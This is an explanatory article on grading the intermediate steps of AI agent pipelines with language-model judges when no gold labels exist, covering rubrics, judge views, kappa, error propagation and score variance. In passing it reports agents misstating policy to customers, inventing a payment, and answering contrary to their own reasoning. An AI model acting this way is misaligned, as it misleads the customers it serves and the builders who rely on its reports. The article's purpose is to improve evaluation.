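# Scoring the steps of AI agent pipelines with language-model judges when there are no labels

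## What is being scored, and why there are no labels

An agent pipeline is a system in which language models carry out a task through several linked steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a calculator. For example, one model call writes a plan, another retrieves documents, another calculates a number, and another writes the reply. An intermediate output is what a step passes to later steps, rather than the final result. A trace is the log of one run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order. A subtask is a kind of work that recurs within a pipeline, such as retrieving a document or checking a result.

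People who build pipelines want to know how good each step is. The usual method is to compare the step's output with a gold label, a verdict they can treat as correct because it comes from an expert, a known answer or a test. Intermediate outputs rarely have gold labels, so builders prompt another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to grade them. Whether those grades can be trusted is a separate question that is harder to answer than it looks.

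### An invented example

Take an invented system, the accounts pipeline, which answers questions about companies from their published accounts. A user asks whether Harrow Foods, an equally invented company, could cover its interest bill more easily in 2025 than in 2024. The pipeline works in four steps:

1. The planner lists the searches to run: the annual reports for both years, then the income statement in each.
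2. The extractor copies out the figures. For 2024 it finds an operating profit of 84 million and an interest expense of 21 million; for 2025, 90 million and 20 million.
3. The calculator divides profit by interest and gets 4.0 for 2024 and 4.5 for 2025.
4. The writer replies that yes, interest cover improved, from 4.0 to 4.5.

Real systems are structured in much the same way. The system in *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) answers questions about US companies' filings with their securities regulator. It splits a question into sub-questions and drafts a structured answer to each from retrieved evidence. These drafts can include computations and note missing data. The system then merges them, and a final step writes the reply.

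### Why the steps have no gold labels

The planner could have gone straight to the note on finance costs, or looked for a ratio that Harrow Foods publishes itself and then checked it. Both plans are fine, so no single plan can serve as the answer key. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with an existing test set for tool-using agents, which gave one correct sequence of steps per request although other sequences worked as well. Scoring against that one sequence penalizes good work, and writing out every valid sequence takes too much effort. *DynSTEER* (2026) raises the same objection to evaluators that rely on one reference path. An answer key for the final result can also miss valid outcomes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes a model that "failed" a flight-booking test because it had found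 a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

The extractor is different, since there is a correct figure for Harrow's interest expense. But someone has to look up the correct value for every figure in every run, and traces are long. For *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent traces with errors marked step by step, a first pass took annotators 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and four rounds of checking brought the total to roughly two hours. Reviewing errors that a judge has already flagged is also slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), this took professional annotators 20 to 30 minutes per trace. The resulting labels can still have errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reviewed TRAIL's annotations and found that related errors were sometimes marked on the tool call and sometimes on the model call, and that some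 written justifications contradicted the text they referred to.

Checking the final answer doesn't show which steps were correct. Suppose the extractor misreads the units and records all of Harrow's figures as thousands instead of millions. The error cancels in the division, so the ratios still come out at 4.0 and 4.5 and the reply is right. Now suppose the extractor makes no mistakes but the calculator divides interest by profit. The reply is wrong, and a builder who blames every step in a failed run will wrongly mark down the extractor.

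*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows the first problem in a real run of a system that answers trivia questions by sending sub-questions to worker agents. The final answer, the actor Bill McCutcheon, was correct, but the system had spent eight search cycles on a question that led to Charlie Chaplin and then Marlon Brando. When it asked a worker whether McCutcheon was an actor, the worker's reasoning identified him as a software engineer, but the worker still answered yes.

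How often a successful run contains a fault depends on what counts as a fault. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied runs of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers and a program checks the database at the end. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a procedural violation, such as misstating the policy to the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs on the successor test, though it counts some acts that may be harmless, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The first paper relies on an LLM judge to find the violations. Both papers count whole runs, so neither gives a fault rate for steps, but their counts are enough to rule out the shortcut.

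### From grading chat answers to grading steps

LLM judging began with chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first studied it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level raters on which answers were better, and gave the same comparisons to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result did much to make LLM judging respectable, but it concerned people's preferences between finished answers, which is a different matter from whether an extractor read the right line of a table.

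In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to intermediate work. They gave three code-writing agents 55 software tasks with a total of 365 requirements, many of them intermediate milestones, and had three experts decide which requirements each agent had met. Pairs of experts disagreed on 10% to 30% of the verdicts. The experts' work took 86.5 hours in total, including the time to reach a consensus. An ordinary LLM judge matched that consensus on 60% to 84% of requirements, depending on which agent it was judging. A judge that was itself an agent, able to locate and open the project's files, matched it on 84% to 90%, in about two hours and for about $31.

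By 2026 the unit being scored had shrunk to a single model call. The judges in Pisupati and colleagues' *Counsel* read the agent's input at one step and what it did in response, then wrote a short critique and answered yes or no on whether the step contained an error. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires more judgments about each step of a computer-use agent: which subgoal the step serves, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it or completed it.

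### Three forms of verdict

A judge's prompt contains a rubric (the written criteria and the scale) and a view (whatever part of the trace and the documents the judge is given). The verdict usually takes one of three forms.

The judge can score one output by itself, for example by rating Harrow's search plan from 1 to 5. It can also choose the better of two outputs, such as plans from two different planners, with a tie allowed. Or it can check an output against a list of yes/no criteria, such as whether a figure comes from the income statement, is for the right year, and has the right units.

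Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between pairwise comparisons and single scores. Comparisons multiply quickly, since ten candidate planners make 45 pairs. Single scores avoid that, but they can miss a small difference between two outputs, and they may shift when the builder changes the judge model. A yes/no list shows what went wrong, but it misses any defect that nobody thought to include.

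Many working set-ups mix these forms. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026), judges gave each customer-service conversation five ratings from 1 to 5, a yes/no verdict on whether the agent had made up an action, and a verdict on how the task ended. Under a fixed rule, a conversation passed only if the task ended acceptably, the rating for following the workflow was at least 4, and the agent had not made up an action. In another part of the study, the judges picked the better of two summaries.

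The kind of accuracy a builder needs from the judge depends on how the verdict is used. To find the faulty step in a failed run, the judge has to be right about that particular output. To choose between two models or prompts for a subtask, the judge only has to get the average difference right, so an error that affects both candidates equally does no harm. When filtering traces for a training set, a builder can discard some good ones as long as the bad ones are removed too. When the score is used as a reward in training, the model will learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs that the judge scores highly by mistake.

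### Repeatable and wrong

The easiest property of a judge to check is self-agreement, which is whether it gives the same verdict when it scores the same item again. But builders care about validity, which is how closely the score tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. A judge can give the same verdict every time even if its scores don't track that quality at all.

Suppose the accounts pipeline has extracted 100 interest figures. An accountant checks them and finds that 60 are right. For the other 40, the extractor took the cash that the company paid in interest, from the cash flow statement, instead of the interest expense for the year. The judge is given only the page that the extractor cited, and it passes any figure that appears there with the word "interest" beside it. All 100 figures meet that test, so they all pass, and they all pass again when the judge is rerun. The judge's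 self-agreement is 100%, but it is right about only 60 of the figures, and more runs would repeat the same 40 mistakes.

In practice, how often a judge repeats its own verdicts can be a poor guide to whether those verdicts are right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a judge read 2,160 customer-service conversations twice. It repeated its verdict on 98.2% of them but agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database on only 56.2%. These verdicts are on whole conversations, and there is no comparable figure for single steps. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) made 941 decisions on agents' work twice. It repeated slightly fewer of its verdicts, 96.71%, but agreed with human verdicts about 96.5% of the time.

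How often a judge disagrees with itself does set a minimum for its error rate. If two runs return opposite verdicts on the same yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, so the average error rate of the two runs is at least half the rate at which they differ. A judge that contradicts itself on 20% of items is wrong on at least 10% of them on average. But a judge that agrees with itself isn't necessarily accurate, because both runs can return the same wrong verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested how consistent GPT-4's verdicts were when they swapped the order of the two answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that the gain might not mean better accuracy.

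### Counting a judge's mistakes

Measuring validity requires at least some gold labels. Suppose the builder gives the judge a better view, the accountant checks 200 of the extractor's outputs, and the builder compares the judge's verdicts with the accountant's. The numbers are again invented.

| | Accountant: defective | Accountant: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 30 | 16 | 46 |
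| Judge passes it | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Recall is the share of real defects that the judge flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags as defective, here 16 out of 160, or 10%. Neither number means much without the other, because a judge can reach perfect recall by flagging everything. For example, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in customer-service runs, and a small judge model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs and 100% of the clean ones.

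With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of the judge's flags that are correct depends on how common defects are. In the table, 30 of the 46 flags are correct, about two in three. If the extractor improves until only 40 outputs in 1,000 are defective and the judge does not change, it catches 30 defects and raises 96 false alarms, so only about one flag in four is correct.

The table also gives the raw agreement between judge and accountant: 30 plus 144 out of 200, or 87%. That figure flatters the judge. Most outputs are sound, so two people passing nearly everything at random would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side flags:

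κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here the judge flags 23% of outputs and the accountant 20%. By chance they would both flag 0.23 × 0.20 = 0.046 of the outputs and both pass 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.616, so *e* is 0.662. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that passed all 200 outputs would agree with the accountant 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

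Zhuge and colleagues found a version of the lazy judge. Their ordinary LLM judge agreed with the experts on 84% of requirements for the coding agent MetaGPT, largely because MetaGPT met few requirements and the judge tended to mark requirements as unmet. Agreement fell to 60% for OpenHands, an agent that met about twice as many.

Human annotators also disagree about which step caused a failure. Two annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) independently picked the decisive faulty step in the same coding runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73. Even a judge that never erred would therefore appear to make mistakes when scored against either annotator's labels.

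When kappa is calculated between two judges, neither judge's verdicts are gold labels, so a high kappa doesn't show that either judge is right. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each gave 9,874 pass/fail verdicts on the same checklist items. They agreed on 92.76%, with a kappa of 0.717. DeepSeek failed 648 items that Qwen passed, while Qwen failed only 67 that DeepSeek passed. Either DeepSeek was too strict or Qwen was too lenient, and it would take human verdicts on those 715 items to find out which.

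## Choosing the unit, the judge's view and the scoring rule

Evaluators have to decide how much of a run the judge grades at a time, what it reads, and how it reaches a verdict before they can count its mistakes. Each choice can change the scores even if the pipeline stays the same.

### How much to grade at once

A judge can grade a single model call, a subtask made up of several calls, or a whole run. In the accounts pipeline, finding one interest figure might take four calls: open the report, search for "interest", open the wrong page, then open the right page and copy the number. A judge grading each call would fail the third, while a judge grading the subtask would count the extraction as a success with a little wasted work. Someone choosing a model for extraction mostly cares about the final figure, but someone repairing the search tool cares about the third call.

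Grading only the final output takes little compute but misses many failed steps. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had experts rate 987 steps from 150 runs of three business workflows, and the experts rated 195 of them as failures. A judge that read only the final output caught 41% of those failures, while a judge that graded every step separately caught 67%. The 41% is low partly because a judge that sees only the final output can detect an earlier failure only if it visibly affects that output.

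Grading every step also has problems. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps by tool-using agents as helpful, neutral or harmful. Language-model judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, such as a reasonable search that found nothing, and often called them helpful. Averaging over steps can also make a weak agent look better than it is. The smallest of the study's five agents completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

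The subtask is usually a sensible default unit to score because it ends in an intermediate output that someone can check, and the builder can often replace the model or prompt that produced it. AgentEval takes a similar approach to retries, keeping the last attempt's output as the step's result.

The builder also has to decide whether a score measures the agent's process or its outcome. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) score the two separately. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. People find process harder to judge. Two annotators agreed less on process (kappa of 0.45) than on outcomes (0.57).

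### Errors inherited from earlier steps

Suppose the extractor copies Harrow Foods' cash interest paid in 2025 (12 million) instead of its interest expense (20 million). The calculator divides 90 by 12 and gets 7.5, and the writer reports that interest cover jumped from 4.0 to 7.5. All three outputs are wrong, although only the extractor made a mistake. A judge that compares each output with the truth will fail all three steps, and the builder may waste a week on the calculator's prompt.

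*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) describes a real case in which a booking agent invented a payment of $2,613, more than the reservation cost. This kept the agent from making the booking, and three more errors followed.

Researchers disagree about how to penalize such errors. Rosset and colleagues grade each step on whether it was reasonable given the information available at that point. One of their tasks was to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

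Fan and colleagues, by contrast, count every later step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for one decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later step was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that step, because the run could still have recovered until then.

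Now add a checker to the accounts pipeline, with the job of comparing each figure with the filing before the writer starts, and suppose it passes the 12 million. The three rules give different verdicts on the same run:

| Rule | Extractor | Calculator | Checker | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each step on what it had (Rosset and colleagues) | faulty | sound | faulty | sound |
| Carry the error forward (Fan and colleagues) | faulty | faulty | faulty | faulty |
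| Find one decisive step (Chen and colleagues) | not charged | not charged | decisive | not charged |

The first rule works best for choosing a model for each step, because it doesn't penalize the calculator for the extractor's mistake. Carrying errors forward makes more sense for choosing between whole runs. Fan and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight attempts at research questions, with and without carrying errors forward. Without it, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. These percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests a test of 53 questions, so the drop with Gemini would be only three questions and the rise with DeepSeek only two.

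AgentEval separates inherited errors from new ones automatically. The procedure has three stages:

1. A program turns the trace into a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its output. The graph can't contain loops, so the program lays out retries one after another.
2. The judge, GPT-4o, grades the steps in order from 1 to 5. It reads each step's output together with the outputs that fed into it, but not the scores of earlier steps. It grades the plan against the user's request, and later steps against what they received.
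3. A score below a threshold, 3 for most kinds of step, counts as a failure. If any step that fed into the failed step also failed, the program marks the failure as inherited from the lowest-scoring of them. Otherwise it marks the step as a root cause.

With the graph, the judge caught 89% of the failing steps instead of 67%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 15% to 7%. The system named the same root cause as the experts in 72% of cases with the graph and 38% without it. Pairs of experts agreed with each other in 81% of cases. Across all 450 test runs, 535 of the 847 failed steps (63%) had inherited their failure from an earlier step.

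The rule in the third stage can't explain the better recall, because it only relabels steps that the judge has already marked as failed. But the graph also determines which earlier outputs the judge reads, so the extra recall probably comes from a better choice of those outputs.

The rule can also hide mistakes. If the extractor copies the wrong figure and the calculator also divides the wrong way round, the calculator's failure counts as inherited, and the builder won't learn of it until the extractor works. *DeFA* (2026), a later method, tests each suspect step more directly, by checking whether a correct alternative was possible at that point and would have turned the failure into a success. Guo and colleagues tried a version of this on 30 failed runs. They replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output and regraded the later steps, and the scores improved in 26 runs.

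Most of AgentEval's evidence comes from one organisation's workflows, whose steps mostly run in sequence. On outside tests of customer service and code editing, recall was still 78% to 83%, but root-cause accuracy fell to between 52% and 61%. In a simulation, the graph's advantage nearly disappeared once about 60% of traces had loops or branches that didn't fit it.

### What the judge reads

If the judge reads only the step's output, it can catch a missing unit, a badly formed table or a plan that contradicts itself. It can't tell whether Harrow's interest expense was 20 million, so this view is nearly useless for scoring an extractor, although it leaks very little.

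Giving the judge each step's inputs helps a great deal. Chen and colleagues asked a model to find the decisive step in 220 failed runs. It was right 30% of the time with the full trace and 19% of the time without the steps' inputs. Accuracy at naming the responsible component fell less, from 66% to 56%. Even 30% is poor for deciding which step to repair. To score the extractor, the judge needs the pages the extractor searched as well as the one it cited, or the judge can't detect that a better figure was available.

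A judge that has the policy document can catch violations that look like good work. If the firm requires every figure to come from the audited statements, a correct number from a press release breaks the rule, but the trace alone wouldn't show the violation. The builder should check whether the model had the same document when it ran the step. If it didn't, a low score may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

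Later steps can show whether an output was useful. For example, a strange search may turn out to have found the one note that mattered. Fan and colleagues think judges struggle with neutral steps partly because the value of those steps often appears only later. But a judge that reads later steps can also copy a verdict from them. If the checker writes that the interest figure looks wrong, the judge can repeat the complaint without opening the filing. That is fine for debugging, but it is little evidence that the judge could have found the error itself.

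Of the things a judge might see, the final result biases its score for a step the most. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites similar shifts in language models that compared clinical timelines. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault, "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the steps and looks only at whether the answer is right. A judge that knows Harrow's ratios came out right may pass the extraction even if the units are wrong.

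In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this leak on whole runs. Their agents wrote tests for known software bugs, and the judge graded how well each agent had worked. A run counted as good if its test failed on the buggy code, passed once the real fix was in, and still failed after an unrelated change. Neither the agent nor the judge could see this outcome. Of 1,255 runs, 208 were good. The researchers compared the judge's scores with the outcomes using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good run scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5.

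| What the 32-billion-parameter judge read | AUC |
|---|---|
| The trace | 0.728 |
| The trace without raw tool outputs | 0.718 |
| The trace and the correct fix | 0.744 |
| The trace and the result of running the test on the buggy code | 0.831 |

Only the last change, from showing the judge the test result, was larger than chance could explain. All 208 good runs were among the 722 whose test ran and failed on the buggy code, so the judge could gain a lot simply by marking down the other 533. The builder already knew which runs those were, so the gain may not mean that the judge became better at assessing runs. It is better to hide the test result from the judge and combine it with the judge's score afterwards.

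When Yan and colleagues did that, the 32-billion-parameter judge raised the AUC of a prediction from the test result and cost by 0.050. The gains from four smaller judges were indistinguishable from zero. Eight simple counts, such as how often the agent searched or ran its own test, provided most of the same information as the large judge, which added only 0.020 once they were included. A builder would do well to log such counts before paying for a judge. Smaller judges may also need to see more of the agent's work, since hiding the tool outputs lowered a 14-billion-parameter judge's AUC by 0.047.

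Hindsight is useful when the builder knows that a run failed and wants to know where. Chen and colleagues' model found the decisive step in 30% of runs when it had the correct answer and 26% when it didn't. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) also found that having the answer helped all three methods it compared. The two papers' results differ on how to present the trace. In the older paper, a model was best at finding the faulty step when it read the log step by step. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reading the whole trace at once was better, at 28% against 17% for reading step by step. This may be partly because the older logs left out the steps' inputs.

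Information unrelated to the task can also leak into a judge's scores. If an earlier score stays in the judge's context, the next score can shift towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning as remedies in one case, and neither reduced the effect, so it is safer to remove the earlier score.

*K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, specifies precisely what its judges see. They get the task, the final answer, a list of every tool call and error, and read-only access to the files the agent produced. They opened about four files per assessment. The organisers remove the model's name and its cost per token, since prices can reveal the vendor, but writing style can still identify a model.

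### From reading to score

Yes/no criteria work well when something in the text can settle them. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), language-model judges and people checked research reports against detailed lists of criteria. With yes/no verdicts, their agreement was 0.72–0.76 on macro F1, a measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. When graders could also give partial credit, agreement fell to 0.53–0.57, partly because a third option creates more ways to disagree.

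*OpenBioRQ* (2026) replaced free-form scores with a fixed checklist, and the correlation between its LLM judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82, but it had no human ratings to compare the judges with. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a procedure for clarifying rubrics raised agreement between judges on a set of summaries but did not detectably change their agreement with experts. Splitting the rubric into a list of smaller criteria alone slightly lowered agreement between judges.

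A yes/no question can still be subjective. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with people 78% to 84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether it was clear how to carry it out. "Is this figure from the income statement?" is a better criterion than "Is this extraction careful?", which leaves the judge to decide what "careful" means.

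If quality comes in degrees, as it does for a search plan, a short scale is reasonable. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score the same 150 texts on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100, and 0.805 from 0 to 10. These results give no overall reason to prefer the popular 0-to-10 scale, although the differences are small and that scale did best on one of the six sets of texts. The study used single texts rather than pipeline steps and didn't test yes/no verdicts.

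Each level of a scale needs a written description. AgentEval's rubric for choosing a tool gives 5 for the best available tool, 3 for the right kind of tool but a poor choice within that kind, and 1 for a tool that can't do the job. The prompt also includes five worked examples across the range, and removing them lowered agreement with experts from a kappa of 0.84 to 0.76. Agreement was weakest, at 0.69, on steps the experts scored 3, so a builder who needs a pass/fail decision needs a clear description of the middle level.

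When a rubric has several criteria, it is better to combine their ratings with a fixed formula than to ask the judge for an overall impression. The judge in Yan and colleagues' study gave five separate ratings and an overall score in the same reply. The plain average of the five ratings had an AUC of 0.728, while the overall score had 0.705. Computing the average requires no extra call to the judge, and the separate ratings let the builder see which criterion changed.

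The criteria should be written before the judge sees the trace. Rosset and colleagues first used a single model call to write and apply the rubric, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Their early rubrics also included requirements that nobody had asked for, such as ticket information and web links when the request was to find a concert and some songs by the artists. They now generate the rubric from the task alone and mark some criteria as conditional. A criterion whose condition never arises is left out of both the points earned and the points available.

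Comparisons work better for judging plans than for checking figures. A judge may find it easier to pick the better of two search plans than to score each one. But if two extractors both copy the wrong figure, a comparison can still rate one above the other. The order in which the answers are presented also affects the verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the two answers changed 12% to 15% of the stronger judges' verdicts and 32% of the weakest judge's. The builder should run both orders and count a reversal as a tie. For whole runs, *BabelJudge* (2026) identifies two more risks, that judges prefer the longer run and that they miss wrong values in tool calls.

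Asking the judge for reasons before its verdict usually helps. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B labelled 63.2% of steps correctly when it reasoned first and 57.1% when it didn't. GPT-5.2 was one exception, as its chat version scored 74.8% and its reasoning version 71.0%.

The reasons a judge gives don't reliably show what drove its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to answers, such as the year they were written or whether an expert wrote them. The labels changed the verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned them. Having the judge quote the line that settles each criterion is more useful, because a program can check that the line exists.

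The judge also needs a "cannot tell" option. Without one, it has to guess when its view leaves out a page it needs. A middle score is a poor substitute, because a 3 counts as mediocre work in the average when the real problem is the missing page. If the judge often answers "cannot tell" on one subtask, the builder should probably widen its view. The builder should also count the real defects among the "cannot tell" items, since a judge could otherwise appear more accurate by skipping everything difficult.

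### A rubric for the extractor

In one possible setup for the step that extracts figures, the unit is a single figure as the extractor outputs it after any retries.

The judge reads the planner's request; the extractor's figure, unit, currency and page reference; the page the extractor cited; and the full income statement, cash flow statement and finance-cost note for the requested year. It does not read later steps, the final answer, earlier scores or the model's name.

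**Instructions.** Grade the figure against the request as written. For each criterion, first quote the words or numbers in the filing that settle it. Then answer yes, no or cannot tell.

1. *Company.* Does the figure come from the accounts of the company in the request, at the level requested (the whole group or the parent company alone)?
2. *Item.* Is it the item requested? For "interest expense", accept the charge for the year in the income statement or its note. Answer no for cash interest paid, and no for a net figure after interest income.
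3. *Year.* Is it for the requested year? Answer no if it comes from the neighbouring column.
4. *Value.* Do the digits and the sign match the filing?
5. *Unit.* Do the unit and currency match the heading of the table? Answer no if the filing reports millions and the output records thousands.
6. *Source.* Does the cited page show this figure?

If the extractor reports that the figure is missing, the judge skips criteria 1 to 6 and checks only whether the figure is absent from the supplied pages.

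**Other fault.** Describe any fault that fits none of the criteria. If the request itself looks wrong, say so here and do not count it against the extractor.

**Verdict, which a program computes.**

- *Defective:* any "no" on criteria 1 to 5 or on the missing-figure question.
- *Unresolved:* no such "no", but at least one "cannot tell" on those questions. A person checks the figure.
- *Sound:* everything else.

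A "no" on criterion 6 is counted separately, because a correct figure with a bad page reference needs a different fix. Any entry under "other fault" goes to a person, whatever the verdict.

With this rubric the judge should fail the 12 million on criterion 2, and it should fail the units mistake on criterion 5 even though the final ratio is right. The calculator needs its own rubric, with criteria for whether it divided the right way round and used the figures it received.

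### An ordering agent whose judge left notes nobody used

The line for other faults guards against a problem that Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe in *Catching One in Five*. They work at Lumivate, which runs a chat agent that takes food and drink orders. They tested the version set up for a coffee brand in Singapore, using generated conversations in English and Mandarin with five to nine customer turns each. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and is supposed to place the order only after the customer clearly confirms.

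An LLM judge graded each conversation, or round, on three pass/fail criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate release gate determined whether the round passed.

In a batch of 100 rounds, the gate flagged none, but people reading the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a smaller batch, the automatic checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found.

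The judge's notes suggest that it detected problems the zero doesn't reflect. In 220 rounds, it wrote a suspected-bug note on 125. By the paper's keyword count, 114 of the notes described a problem with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", so anyone reading the scores would have concluded that the agent had a problem with tone.

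Even perfect categories wouldn't have changed the gate's decision, because the gate didn't use the rubric scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or failed one of a few fixed checks. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't replied. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality.

The rubric put what the judge had written in the wrong category, and the gate then did not use it. A better judge model would not have fixed either problem, because the system lost the information after the judge had written it down.

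The judge also seems to have missed some defects, mostly ones that depend on several turns. In one conversation, a customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm the order. Grading the reply requires knowing which order the agent proposed three turns earlier. Catching other defects requires comparing a quoted price with the cart. It is hard to say how many of these misses come from the judge's view, because the paper describes the judge in one place as scoring the transcript and in another as scoring the last turn.

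Some of the notes may be wrong. The 23 confirmed defects come from the batch of 100 rounds and the note counts from the set of 220, and the authors don't report checking each note against a human verdict. Two people independently read a sample of 80 rounds; one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge had left notes on 57% of the 220 rounds. People miss defects too, but the gap is large enough that many of the notes could be false alarms. If the company had connected the notes to the gate, the gate would have blocked more than half of all rounds.

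Zhang and colleagues studied their own product, with one brand and small batches, and a single analyst established the 23 defects. Their generated conversations also had more cancellations, dietary changes and similar complications than ordinary orders, so the share of missed defects may not apply to real customers. They confirmed in the code that the rubric and the gate weren't connected, so that finding doesn't depend on the sample.

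They propose two repairs but have tested neither. The first adds categories for the cart, confirmations, recovery from mistakes and safety, and fails the round if any of them fails. The second shows the judge the cart before and after each turn, along with the order awaiting confirmation. They expect the new categories alone to fix the labels but to catch few of the defects that span several turns.

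## Reducing random variation by repeating and pooling scores

A judge's scores vary even with a good rubric and a sensible view. The judge may give the same search plan 6 out of 10 today and 7 tomorrow, and the planner writes better plans for some questions than for others. To estimate how good the planner is on average, the builder can have the judge score the same plans again, or collect more plans and have it score each one once. Both use extra judge calls, but scoring more plans usually helps far more.

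### The parts of a score

Suppose the judge in the accounts pipeline scores search plans from 0 to 10. A simple model splits each score into four parts:

score = true mean + item difference + judge's bias + run noise

The true mean, which the builder wants to know, is the average quality of the planner's work on this kind of question. The item difference is how far a particular plan is above or below that average. The bias is the constant amount by which the judge scores everything too high or too low. The run noise is the part of the score that changes when the judge scores the same plan again. For example, if the true mean is 6.0, a plan that is 1.2 better than average has a true quality of 7.2. A judge that scores everything 0.8 too high, and scores 0.4 lower than usual on this run, gives the plan 7.6.

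A judge may also misread a particular plan the same way every time. In this model, that error is part of the item difference, because re-running the judge can't distinguish a bad plan from one the judge always misreads as bad.

Write s_item for the standard deviation of the item differences (roughly, their typical size) and s_run for the standard deviation of the run noise. If the judge scores *n* plans *r* times each, the average of all the scores has a standard error of

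SE = √( s_item²/n + s_run²/(n r) )

The standard error is the typical distance between this average and the one the builder would get from an endless supply of plans. With s_item at 1.5 and s_run at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Plans | Scorings of each | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.35 |

Using fifteen extra judge calls to score fifteen new plans halves the error, while using them to re-score the same five plans barely reduces it. Even unlimited re-runs on those five plans would only reduce the error to 0.67, because five plans are a small sample of the planner's work.

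The standard error formula doesn't account for the bias, so more data makes the builder more confident in the wrong number. With 2,000 plans, the standard error falls to 0.04, but the average settles at 6.8 when the true mean is 6.0.

If a judge's bias affects two planners' scores equally, it cancels when the builder compares them. The comparison is more precise if both planners get the same questions and the builder averages the differences, because a hard question then lowers both scores. But the judge may favor one planner's style, and that bias doesn't cancel, however many questions the builder adds. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the size of this effect using 350,000 judgments of complete answers, not pipeline steps. With one judge and a general-purpose rubric, two systems had to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the question set, to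 be reliably told apart even with unlimited questions. The panel behind those figures included a deliberately weak judge, so a builder with a good judge should be able to detect smaller differences. Averaging scores from different judge models can reduce the remaining bias.

Bias from the choice of judge model can be the largest single source of variance in scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) broke down the scores on a safety benchmark and found that differences between judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while differences between items in the same category accounted for 20.8%.

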